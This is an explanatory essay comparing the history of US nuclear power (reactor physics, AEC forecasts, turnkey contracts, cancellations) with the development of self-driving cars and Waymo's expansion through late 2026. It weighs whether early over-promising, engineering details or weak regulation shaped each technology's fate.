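# What the history of nuclear power can teach about deploying self-driving cars

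## Nuclear power, self-driving cars and the comparison between them

Nuclear power is electricity made from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. It supplies nearly a fifth of the electricity in the United States, which has more working reactors than any other country. In a self-driving car, an automated system does all the driving, at least within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Most people who have ridden in one rode in a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet.

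Nuclear power and self-driving cars have almost nothing in common as machines, but writers have compared them because both came with a promise of large public benefit, both can kill people who never chose to use them, and the public has to trust experts whose work few outsiders can check. Some of these writers see the history of nuclear power as a warning against haste, while others see it as a warning against fear.

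### How a power reactor makes heat

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. This splitting, or fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons. If, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction runs at steady power. Operators adjust the power with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

The fuel consists of ceramic uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, high pressure keeps this water liquid at around 300°C. The hot water heats a second loop of water, which boils into steam that drives a turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the steam comes straight from the core. Both types turn only about a third of the heat into electricity, so a plant rated at 1,000 megawatts of electricity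 produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat.

Dropping all the control rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the core keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1 percent after an hour and about half a percent after a day. For the 1,000-megawatt plant, that means about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 megawatts a day later, still enough to boil away around 20 tonnes of water an hour. A shut-down reactor therefore needs cooling for days, which in most plants now running requires pumps powered by the grid or backup generators.

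If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils down and uncovers the fuel. Above roughly 1,200°C, the zirconium in the tubes reacts quickly with steam, which adds more heat and makes hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel melts and slumps towards the bottom of the reactor vessel. This is called a meltdown. It is not a nuclear explosion, because power-plant fuel contains far too little uranium-235 for one. The danger comes from the radioactive fragments that escape from the melting fuel, and how much harm they do depends largely on whether the containment, the thick shell of steel and concrete around most reactors, keeps them in.

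### US nuclear power from 1954 to the present

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It also made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The first large US civil plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

Commercial orders grew quickly after December 1963, when a New Jersey utility bought the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric under a turnkey contract, in which the builder delivers a finished plant at a fixed price and pays for any cost overrun. Orders climbed through the late 1960s and peaked in 1973, when utilities ordered about forty reactors. After the oil shock, growth in electricity demand slowed while interest rates and construction costs rose, and utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s. They eventually cancelled nearly half of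 the roughly 250 reactors they ordered. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, and a separate safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over its regulatory work in January 1975.

The accidents that most people remember came after the cancellations had started:

- **March 1979:** part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, though the containment held in most of the radioactive material.
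- **April 1986:** a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, of a design without a full containment, exploded during a test and spread contamination across Europe.
- **March 2011:** a tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

Countries with access to much the same technology made very different choices about nuclear power. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies have treated risky technologies, sorts them into those that embraced reactors (for example, France), those that stopped building them (the United States), those that chose to close them after Fukushima (Germany) and those that have rejected them for decades (Italy). France launched its programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors.

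A nuclear revival is under way in the United States. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, years behind schedule. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 and wanted to restart. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Supporters of the revival disagree on how fast it can go. *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?*, an exchange in The New Atlantis, comes back to the old question of whether anyone can build reactors on time.

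### How a self-driving car drives

Many times a second, a self-driving car has to identify what is around it, predict what will happen next, and choose what to do.

Most robotaxis sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, a device that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Fortune (2016) reported that the price of one lidar sensor had fallen from about $70,000 to under $8,000 in a few years. The car finds its position by comparing its sensor readings with a detailed stored map. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, then label the objects in view. Engineers train them on huge collections of images and sensor readings in which people have marked pedestrians, trees and other cars.

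Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, beside a row of parked vans. The prediction software assigns probabilities to several paths the cyclist might take, such as carrying straight on or swinging out around a van door. The planning software generates many possible movements for the car and scores each for progress, comfort, legality and the risk of a collision under each of the cyclist's likely paths. The car then steers and brakes to follow the movement with the best score. The software repeats the calculation a fraction of a second later, because everything has moved.

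Engineers have to decide how much weight to give each of those considerations. *How Driverless Cars Think* (2018), a letter by two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a road where everyone else is speeding. A car can be designed always to drive as safely as possible or always to obey the law, but it cannot do both on that road. The developer must choose, because the technology does not determine which goal should come first.

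The trained parts of the system pose a different difficulty, because nobody wrote down the rule by which a network tells a truck from the sky, so nobody can read it to see where it will fail. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the same car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different hours, possibly because the sun has moved. The article also describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and risks being hit from behind. Engineers use the term "edge cases" for unusual situations that push a system outside its design. Jack Stilgoe, in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), gives the examples of a landslide, a street entertainer and an attempted carjacking. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare event that a large fleet will meet some every day.

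Much of the confusion in public debate about self-driving cars comes from driver assistance, a different product that steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Jack Barkenbus describes the levels in between in *Self-Driving Cars* (2018). At levels 1 and 2, the car has one or several assistance features and the driver remains in charge. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a human must take over when alerted. At level 4, it needs no human, within limits. Robotaxis operate at level 4, and no car on sale or for hire has reached level 5.

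A problem with climbing the scale of automation one step at a time is that people stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work. German (2015), in a student paper on Google's programme, reports that Google found this in its own tests, and that the finding pushed the company towards removing the human driver altogether. The first widely reported death in a car under automated control, in 2016, involved a driver who had hardly touched the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

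A level 4 car works only within its operating area, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which its makers designed it. Engineers call this the "operational design domain". A car that handles wide, dry streets in a Phoenix suburb well may be unfit for the same kind of street under snow. The Carnegie Mellon letter therefore objects to approving cars on a count of accident-free miles, which means little unless the test conditions resemble those in which the car will later drive. Barkenbus accepts that level 4 can work in carefully restricted settings, but worries about what happens when companies seeking profit widen them.

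### From the DARPA challenges to the robotaxis of late 2026

An inventor's company demonstrated a radio-controlled car in 1925, and General Motors promised automated motoring at the 1939 World's Fair. The modern industry dates from three contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a desert course of about 140 miles, and none got much farther than seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a similar course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, was the fastest. In November 2007, six teams finished a contest in moving traffic in a mock town.

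Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own programme in 2009. By 2015, German notes, it had 48 cars on public streets in Mountain View, California, and Austin, Texas. The programme became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In December that year Waymo opened a commercial taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, at first with an employee behind the wheel on most trips. In 2020 it began offering rides there to the general public with nobody in the driver's seat.

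Waymo's main American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars injured a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, have since started services, and Baidu runs large fleets in China. Waymo remains well ahead of its American competitors, and most of the public record is about it.

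Waymo has grown fast from a small base. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. By the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo opens cities gradually. In September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver, San Diego and Tampa had begun with riders who had signed up in advance. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a car in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio.

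Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each place. Bloomberg compiled estimates, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passed on at the start of September. The ten largest fleets were these:

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Area served (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
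| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 |

These add up to at least 3,600 cars, which fits the October total of about 4,000 given in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Citing a report by the news site Semafor, Stumpf says Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Given the industry's record, Waymo may not meet these targets.

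The best recent count of rides comes from California, where companies must report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the national figure would be about 600,000 a week. It is probably lower, because new services take time to attract riders. Hubbard also finds that the California cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

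The business also does not yet pay for itself. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Waymo's fleet is also still small. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that its cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a human driver by late October, a distance that all Americans together drive in less than an hour.

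### Three claims and a rival reading

The critical version of the comparison consists of three claims. One is that both industries were over-optimistic, promising more than their engineering could yet deliver, and that companies and governments made plans based on those promises. Gail Marcus, a veteran of the US Department of Energy, wrote in *Self-Driving cars and Nuclear Power, Part 1* (2016) that old predictions about automated cars reminded her of early nuclear forecasts.

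Another view is that large failures begin in engineering details too small to interest anyone outside the control room or the software team, such as a valve that sticks or a number that sets how readily a car enters a crosswalk.

The last problem is one of policy, because the public bodies that should have caught the other two were too weak, too late or too close to the industry. The standard nuclear example is the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. For cars, the critics point to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and orders recalls but does not license self-driving systems before they go on the road.

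The claims support one another, because a company that has promised a date has a reason to expand before it has dealt with the details, and a weak regulator lets it. But one can also be true without the others. An industry that promises little and meets its deadlines could still suffer a disaster from a bad valve, and a strict regulator could be strict about the wrong things.

The rival reading starts from the harm these technologies prevent. Reactors displace coal, whose smoke kills people every year without making news, and self-driving cars might displace drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If fear and heavy regulation held reactors back, then caution led to deaths, and it could do so again on the roads. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* makes this case for cars, predicting large gains in safety and wealth unless lawmakers and regulators get in the way. The New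 Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes a fifty-year argument over nuclear power between advocates who blame irrational fear and researchers who maintain that most plants are still far from safe.

Some writers don't fit neatly into either camp. In an earlier essay, *To get the most out of self-driving cars, tap the brakes* (2018), Barkenbus uses the backlash against nuclear power to argue for a slower rollout. He agrees with the rival reading that public fear is a real obstacle, but thinks that haste provokes it. Cutter's *Mitigating the Risks of Technology Backlash* (2015) had already said that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl curbed reactor construction around the world.

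The comparison appears in short essays, but no book or major paper sets it out in full. *Issues in Science and Technology*, the policy journal that published Stilgoe's essay and Barkenbus's piece on automation levels, would have been a natural place to do so. Stilgoe comes close when he borrows the sociologist Brian Wynne's idea, put forward after Chernobyl, that a new technology is a large experiment carried out in public. But the Carnegie Mellon letter replying to him does not mention nuclear power, and the journal's letters pages for Fall 2018 and Winter 2019 contain nothing on self-driving cars.

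*How autonomous vehicles are like nuclear power* (Raschke, 2025), a personal essay by a rail automation engineer, comes closest to a full statement of the comparison. It touches on all three claims: the belief that a new machine brings no new risks, the setting that someone will be tempted to turn up, and the question of who should operate and oversee dangerous systems. Raschke also supports nuclear power and calls Germany's withdrawal from it a loss, so the essay contains much of the rival reading too.

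Both camps accept that American utilities stopped ordering reactors and that much of the public came to distrust them, but they disagree about the causes. If broken promises and poor engineering came first, public distrust was a sensible response, and the lesson for self-driving cars is to deploy them slowly under a strong regulator. If exaggerated fear came first and led to rules that drove up costs, the lesson is closer to the opposite. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so the accident did not end the growth of a healthy industry. The dates are still consistent with regulation having raised costs since the early 1970s.

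## The view that early promises did the damage

Critics who blame nuclear power's troubles on its early promises usually start with a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel under the sea and much longer lives, but people remember the line about electricity.

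Some defenders of the industry answer that Strauss meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. He did not name an energy source, and they say he could not mention fusion because the AEC's programme on it was secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The rest of the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, when radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", the old name for reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

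Wellock's evidence also weakens the critics' use of the phrase. Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not the agency. Power companies disliked the prediction from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel is only a small part of a customer's bill, and customers would still have to pay for the plant and the wires even if fuel were free. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, recalled that "Nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously." It would be hard to show that any utility ordered a reactor because of it. The promises that influenced investment came about ten years later and concerned prices and quantities.

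### Forecasts for 1980 and 2000

The AEC's early forecasts of nuclear growth were too low. In 1962 it expected 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.) Utilities exceeded both figures. As orders came in, the AEC repeatedly raised its forecasts, and the magazine Resources noted that the high end of each range tended to become the low end of the next.

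Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, give the AEC's 1972 forecast of at least 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 as an example of exaggeration. The government cut its low forecast in 1975, according to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and by 1979 GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was using a much smaller number still. The actual capacities in the table come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

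| Forecast | For the year | Expected (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | 1970 | 5 | 7.0 |
| AEC, 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 51.8 |
| AEC, 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | 51.8 |
| AEC, 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 97.9 |
| AEC, 1974, low case | 2000 | 850 | 97.9 |
| AEC's successor, 1975, low case | 2000 | 625 | 97.9 |
| Government expectations just before Three Mile Island | 2000 | 340 | 97.9 |

The 1972 forecast implied between 800 and 1,500 large reactors by 2000, when the country had 104. Even the low figure exceeds the capacity of all American power stations in 2000, about 810 gigawatts, so much of the mistake concerned electricity in general rather than reactors. *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US energy department by Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), states that demand grew by 7.4 percent a year before the 1973 oil embargo and by 2.9 percent a year after 1975. Over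 28 years, the first rate multiplies demand about sevenfold, while the second little more than doubles it. A forecaster who assumed that the old growth would continue would therefore have been badly wrong, even with perfect knowledge of reactors.

### Turnkey contracts

In 1962 small demonstration reactors were working, but their power cost too much and orders had stopped. Westinghouse then sold two larger reactors, with help from the AEC, at around $180 per kilowatt of capacity, when a coal plant cost between $110 and $160. In December 1963 General Electric offered to build Oyster Creek without subsidy for $132 per kilowatt. Because uranium cost less than coal per unit of electricity, Oyster Creek looked cheaper overall than a coal plant on the same site. These figures come from *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), by Montgomery and Quirk, two economists at the California Institute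 of Technology.

General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek. In one version of the story, its engineers hoped to learn enough from the first plant to break even by the third. The contract's price reflected what one manufacturer was willing to charge, but the AEC's chairman told President Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough", according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Westinghouse matched the offer, and by mid-1966 the two companies had sold thirteen reactors under turnkey contracts (fourteen by Gillespie and colleagues' count, which includes a plant with a capped price).

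Montgomery and Quirk estimate that the manufacturers lost more than $1 billion on the thirteen plants. Utilities reported paying about $1.25 billion for them, while a cost model made for the AEC puts the cost of building them at $2.33 billion. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a utility paid $128 million for two reactors that cost an estimated $329 million. They call the losses "educated guesses" because earlier estimates from the engineering firm behind the model had proved inaccurate, but letters from executives at the two companies point to a similar total.

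A utility considering a reactor in 1966 could see the prices but not the losses, because the manufacturers absorbed the overruns and, as the American Nuclear Society notes, people in the industry did not discuss them widely. General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, before any turnkey plant was finished. Utilities kept ordering reactors, though they would now have to pay for any overruns themselves. Gillespie and colleagues count 44 such orders in the next year and a half. About 45 utilities had ordered or built reactors before Oyster Creek entered service at the end of 1969. By the time full-scale plants of both main types were running, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity.

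The reactors on order were also much larger than any that had run. Manufacturers were selling units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but there was operating experience only with units up to about 200. They called this "design by extrapolation", and it had worked reasonably well for coal plants until the mid-1960s.

Montgomery and Quirk tabulate the cost estimates that utilities filed with the government, which show how expected costs rose above the turnkey price. For reactors ordered in 1966 without a fixed price, the average estimate in January 1967 was $122 per kilowatt, even lower than Oyster Creek's price. For those still under construction, it was $188 in 1971, $277 in 1973 and $429 in 1976. General inflation explains only a small part of the rise. Whether regulators or builders were more to blame for the rest is a separate dispute, but most buyers had committed themselves before anyone could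 have settled it.

There were some warnings. General Electric admitted in its annual report that the commitments it had made to win customers were hurting its earnings. In 1967 the president of the National Coal Association, who had an obvious interest in the matter, correctly argued that the turnkey prices therefore made coal look less competitive than it was.

Montgomery and Quirk do not accept that the turnkey plants were meant to lure utilities into buying reactors. Most of the reasons Westinghouse gave for its overruns, including a jump in the annual growth of labour costs from 5 percent to 30, appeared only after the contracts had ended, and the manufacturers could predict the future no better than their customers could. Utilities also had other reasons to buy. Reactors protected them against rising coal prices and made no smoke, and regulators allowed them profits in proportion to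 the capital they invested. However, another article in Resources reports that the manufacturers later acknowledged "price shading" to open up the market. Part of the discount was therefore deliberate, but General Electric and Westinghouse probably did not intend to lose a billion dollars, and they seem to have believed much of what they promised.

American buyers ordered 259 reactors up to 2003 and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration. Orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975. The two new reactors at Vogtle are the first that an American utility ordered after 1973 and finished. Utilities cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, before Three Mile Island, and 71 afterwards. Cancellations make up a larger share when measured by capacity, because the later orders were for bigger plants. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing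 and future capacity* puts the cancelled plants at 172 gigawatts, against 130 for all American reactors now running, retired or planned.

### Dates for self-driving cars

Car companies made promises about dates instead of prices. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) collects many of these promises, and Quartz (2019) made an earlier list when the first deadlines were arriving. The table also includes a remark by Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who said in 2012 that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car.

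| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, early 2000s | A third of ground forces autonomous by 2015 | The armed forces came nowhere near it |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Rides for ordinary people within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Wang Jing, Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers by 2020 | Baidu began charging for fully driverless taxi rides in 2022, in parts of two cities |
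| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A hands-free drive from New York to Los Angeles within a year | Tesla missed the date; it opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Lyft gave up its own development in 2021, and people still drive most of its cars |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2017 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals on the road by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
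| General Motors, 2018 | Mass production of such a car by 2019 | General Motors never did it, and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |

Expectations were even higher outside the companies. Rinehart cites a Business Insider projection that 10 million autonomous vehicles would be on the road by 2020. As of late 2026, Waymo has about 4,000.

Uber and Argo AI were the best-known companies to leave the field. Uber started carrying passengers in test cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, with employees at the wheel, and stopped testing for most of 2018 after its fatal crash in Arizona. In December 2020 it handed its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Rinehart links the decision to the pandemic, which put ride-hailing companies under pressure to cut costs. In October 2022 Argo AI's two large backers, Ford and Volkswagen, withdrew and the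 company closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell immediately.

Darcy (2022), in *Selling Technology*, dates the end of the enthusiasm to 2018, when two crashes shook the confidence of the public and the industry. If the crashes ended it, missed deadlines deserve less of the blame. But accidents alone do not explain why Volkswagen and Ford gave up on Argo. Volkswagen agreed to invest in 2019, after the crashes, and Ford kept funding Argo until 2022. Argo was spending heavily, and its owners could no longer see when it would earn anything.

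Some of the forecasts came true, but late and on a smaller scale. The ride that Brin expected by 2017 became available to the public three years later, in about 50 square miles of Phoenix suburbs. Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in 2024, but people in most of the United States still can't hail one of its cars. Zoox began carrying the public in a car without a steering wheel in Las Vegas in September 2025, six years after General Motors' date for such a car, with a small fleet that served a short list of destinations.

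Musk's forecasts show another way a prediction can partly come true. In September 2020 he said that Tesla would start testing fully self-driving cars "in a month or so", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Self-Driving Cars Are Coming, but Are We Ready?* (2020). Tesla released test software to some customers that October, but they had to keep watching the road, so the software counted as driver assistance by the usual definitions.

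The forecasts that have failed most completely are about privately owned cars that could drive people anywhere. The successes all involve fleets that a company maintains and keeps within an operating area it has chosen.

### How the promises got ahead of the engineering

A short demonstration reveals almost nothing about rare failures. Rinehart quotes a study by Waymo and insurance researchers in which human drivers had 4.68 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one in about 214,000 miles. A self-driving car a hundred times worse would crash about every 2,140 miles, which would make it too dangerous to deploy in a city. It would still finish a 20-mile demonstration route without a crash 99 times out of 100, and its passengers would see the same smooth drive as in an excellent car. A company can also choose the route and film it more than once. In 2016, Tesla released a video of a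 car that seemed to drive itself. An engineer later testified, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, that the company had staged the video and that the car had crashed during filming.

Buyers of nuclear plants had a similar problem. The early reactors showed that a chain reaction could make electricity reliably on a small scale, but buyers could not tell from them what a plant five times larger would cost or which of its parts would wear out.

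People had a financial reason to name early dates. Developing a self-driving car costs billions of dollars before it carries a paying passenger, and Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion by late 2022. A founder who told investors to wait until 2035 would have struggled to compete for funding with one who said 2020. Tesla also raised money from its customers by selling, from October 2016, a "Full Self-Driving" package that did not yet exist. Public agencies have budgets to defend too. In 1956 a congressman attacked Strauss over the industry's slow progress. Strauss replied with the date on which a group of utilities would break ground on a reactor near Detroit, though his own agency had not yet decided whether to permit it.

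None of this proves bad faith. Musk may well have meant it when he told Fortune in 2015 that self-driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is". Investors would have rewarded the forecast whether or not he believed it, so his motive matters less than it might seem.

Competition can spread one company's optimism to its rivals. Westinghouse followed General Electric into turnkey contracts because it would otherwise have lost the market. The evidence is weaker for self-driving cars. Baidu, Toyota, Honda and the head of the Renault–Nissan alliance all settled on about 2020, and Ford and Lyft on 2021. They may have copied one another, but they were also watching the same rapid progress in image recognition and the same fall in sensor prices, and could have reached the same wrong date independently. It is more plausible that rivalry kept the dates in place once the engineers had doubts,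 since the first company to postpone would have seemed to be behind.

### Gail Marcus on old predictions

Gail Marcus compared the two technologies in *Self-Driving cars and Nuclear Power, Part 1*, an essay she wrote in September 2016, at the height of these forecasts. She describes reading about forecasters in 1958 and 1969 who seemed to think automated driving was coming soon. They reminded her of a talk she gave in the early 2000s on new reactor designs, including one cooled by molten salt. A man in the audience gently objected to the word "new" because he had worked on molten-salt reactors some fifty years before, as part of a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft.

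Marcus does not conclude that the promises did the damage. She lists many reasons why a technology may not arrive on time, including high cost, a better alternative, a lack of need and politics. Any of these can change over fifty years, so something that failed once may succeed on the second or third attempt. She was hopeful about both self-driving cars and advanced reactors, and wanted their supporters to look for obstacles early. The driverless taxis that have since appeared fit her account better than they fit the view that exaggerated promises ruin a technology.

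A week later, in *Self-Driving Cars and Nuclear Power, Part 2* (2016), she turned to predictions about side effects. Self-driving cars might save fuel if they crashed so rarely that makers could leave out heavy safety equipment. They might also waste fuel, because people would accept longer commutes or let their cars circle the block to avoid paying for parking. She noted that people had once welcomed the ordinary car as a cure for the pollution that horses left in city streets. She was right to worry about empty cars, though Waymo's cars run empty mostly because taxis have to drive to their next customer.

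### Lives saved as a sales argument

The boldest promise about self-driving cars is that they will prevent road deaths. In *Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson trace how the industry's publicity used the figure of 1.25 million people killed on the world's roads each year. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, predicted in 2018 that self-driving cars would save that many lives annually. Tesla claimed that 900,000 fewer people would die each year if every car were as safe as its own. Bailey and Erickson object that these estimates assume the cars will work everywhere. Developers were designing them for roads with clear markings and drivers who mostly follow the rules, but many of the deaths happen in countries such as India, where road markings are scarce and many roads are in disrepair.

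Their larger complaint is that the promise obscures other remedies. American road deaths peaked in 1972 and then fell for decades because of seat belts, airbags, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving. Bailey and Erickson favour the "Safe System" approach, which began in Europe and Australia in the 1990s. Its planners assume that people will make mistakes, and they design roads so that the mistakes do not kill them. A roundabout, for example, slows cars down and turns head-on or right-angle collisions into glancing ones. After Minnesota adopted the approach, its road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years. In an analysis of 53 countries, those that used it had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines.

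Officials repeated the industry's argument. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, warned against waiting for perfect self-driving cars and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" Bailey and Erickson reply that engineers and policymakers were already working on other solutions, so nobody was simply waiting.

The article shows convincingly that promoters exaggerated, but not that the exaggeration displaced other safety measures. It identifies no city that cancelled a roundabout, or legislature that abandoned a speed limit, because it expected self-driving cars to make the roads safe. Countries that adopt the Safe System approach may also differ from others in wealth, policing and traffic, so it is difficult to tell how much the approach itself achieved.

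Bailey and Erickson also suggested in 2019 that a recent rise in American road deaths might be normal variation. But deaths were still higher in 2023, when Rinehart gives a total of nearly 41,000, than in 2016, when there were about 37,000. Supporters of self-driving cars can take this as proof that the old remedies have stalled, while Bailey and Erickson could answer that most states never seriously tried the best of them. *AVs and Safety*, a reply to their article published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, sensibly argues that self-driving cars are not the only way to make roads safer but are likely to be a major part of the solution.

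### Did optimism cause harm or only disappointment?

The early promises about nuclear power did mostly financial harm. Half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a second. Since most were regulated monopolies, they could often pass the extra costs on to their customers. Investors also lost money in 1983, when a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. The orders that followed the turnkey contracts did more damage than the contracts themselves, because the manufacturers had borne the cost of their own mistake in those contracts. Nine of the thirteen turnkey reactors were still running in 2025, and the utilities that bought them did very well.

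Most of those who lost money on self-driving cars were investors who had chosen the risk or large companies that could survive it. Cities did not close bus routes because Lyft had announced the end of private cars. The more serious harm was to drivers who trusted a system too much. When a company keeps announcing that its cars will soon drive themselves, customers can more easily believe that the cars already do. It is hard to say how many crashes this has caused, because using a car that usually steers well is enough by itself to make drivers stop paying attention.

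Optimism is too common among people who build large things to explain much by itself. The promoters of Britain's railways in the 1840s ruined thousands of investors but left the country with much of its rail network. Wind and solar power had enthusiasts too. Nuclear power differed in how quickly buyers acted on the enthusiasm. Gillespie and colleagues measure the time between the first commercial use of an energy source in the United States and the first year in which companies added more than a gigawatt of it. Nuclear power took 12 years, compared with 23 for natural gas, 26 for wind and 28 for solar. Wind farm developers could study two decades of other people's repair bills before they ordered on a large scale, while the utilities that ordered reactors in 1966 and 1967 had little to go on beyond a price list.

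By this measure, Waymo has so far been closer to wind power. It took eleven years from Google's first tests to a public driverless service, and another six to reach its present size. It could check the results in one city before opening in the next. Under its reported plan, it would grow much faster, about fivefold by the end of 2027.

If the nuclear industry had been honest about costs from the beginning, it might have avoided its losses, but it might also have stayed very small. The AEC later estimated that Oyster Creek cost almost twice what its owner paid. At full price, the plant would have been far more expensive to build than a coal plant, and the utility would probably have burned coal instead.

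## The view that small engineering details decide the outcome

In a 1953 memo, Captain Hyman Rickover explained why prices like the one General Electric put on Oyster Creek ten years later tend to be wrong. Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme, which was then building the power plant of the first nuclear submarine and later directed the construction of Shippingport. He distinguished "academic" reactors, which exist on paper, from "practical" ones, which somebody is trying to build.

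Isegoria's *The tools of the academic-reactor designer are a piece of paper* (2023) reprints his two lists of characteristics. The table pairs the characteristics and applies each pair to a demonstration car driving a chosen route for an audience and to a robotaxi service.

| Academic reactor | Practical reactor | Demonstration car | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Complicated | One route, with an engineer on board | Whole cities, with remote staff and frequent software releases |
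| Small | Large | A handful of cars | More than 4,000 cars, in Waymo's case |
| Cheap | Very expensive | Within reach of a university team | Billions of dollars before any profit |
| Light | Heavy | Little to maintain | Depots for charging, cleaning and repairs |
| Quick to build | Slow to build | A year or two | Eleven years from Google's first tests to public driverless rides |
| Suits many purposes | (Rickover lists no opposite) | Will supposedly drive anywhere one day | Works only in its operating area |
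| Needs little development | Needs a great deal, on apparently trivial items | An ordinary car with added sensors | Years of work on school buses, floods and road works |
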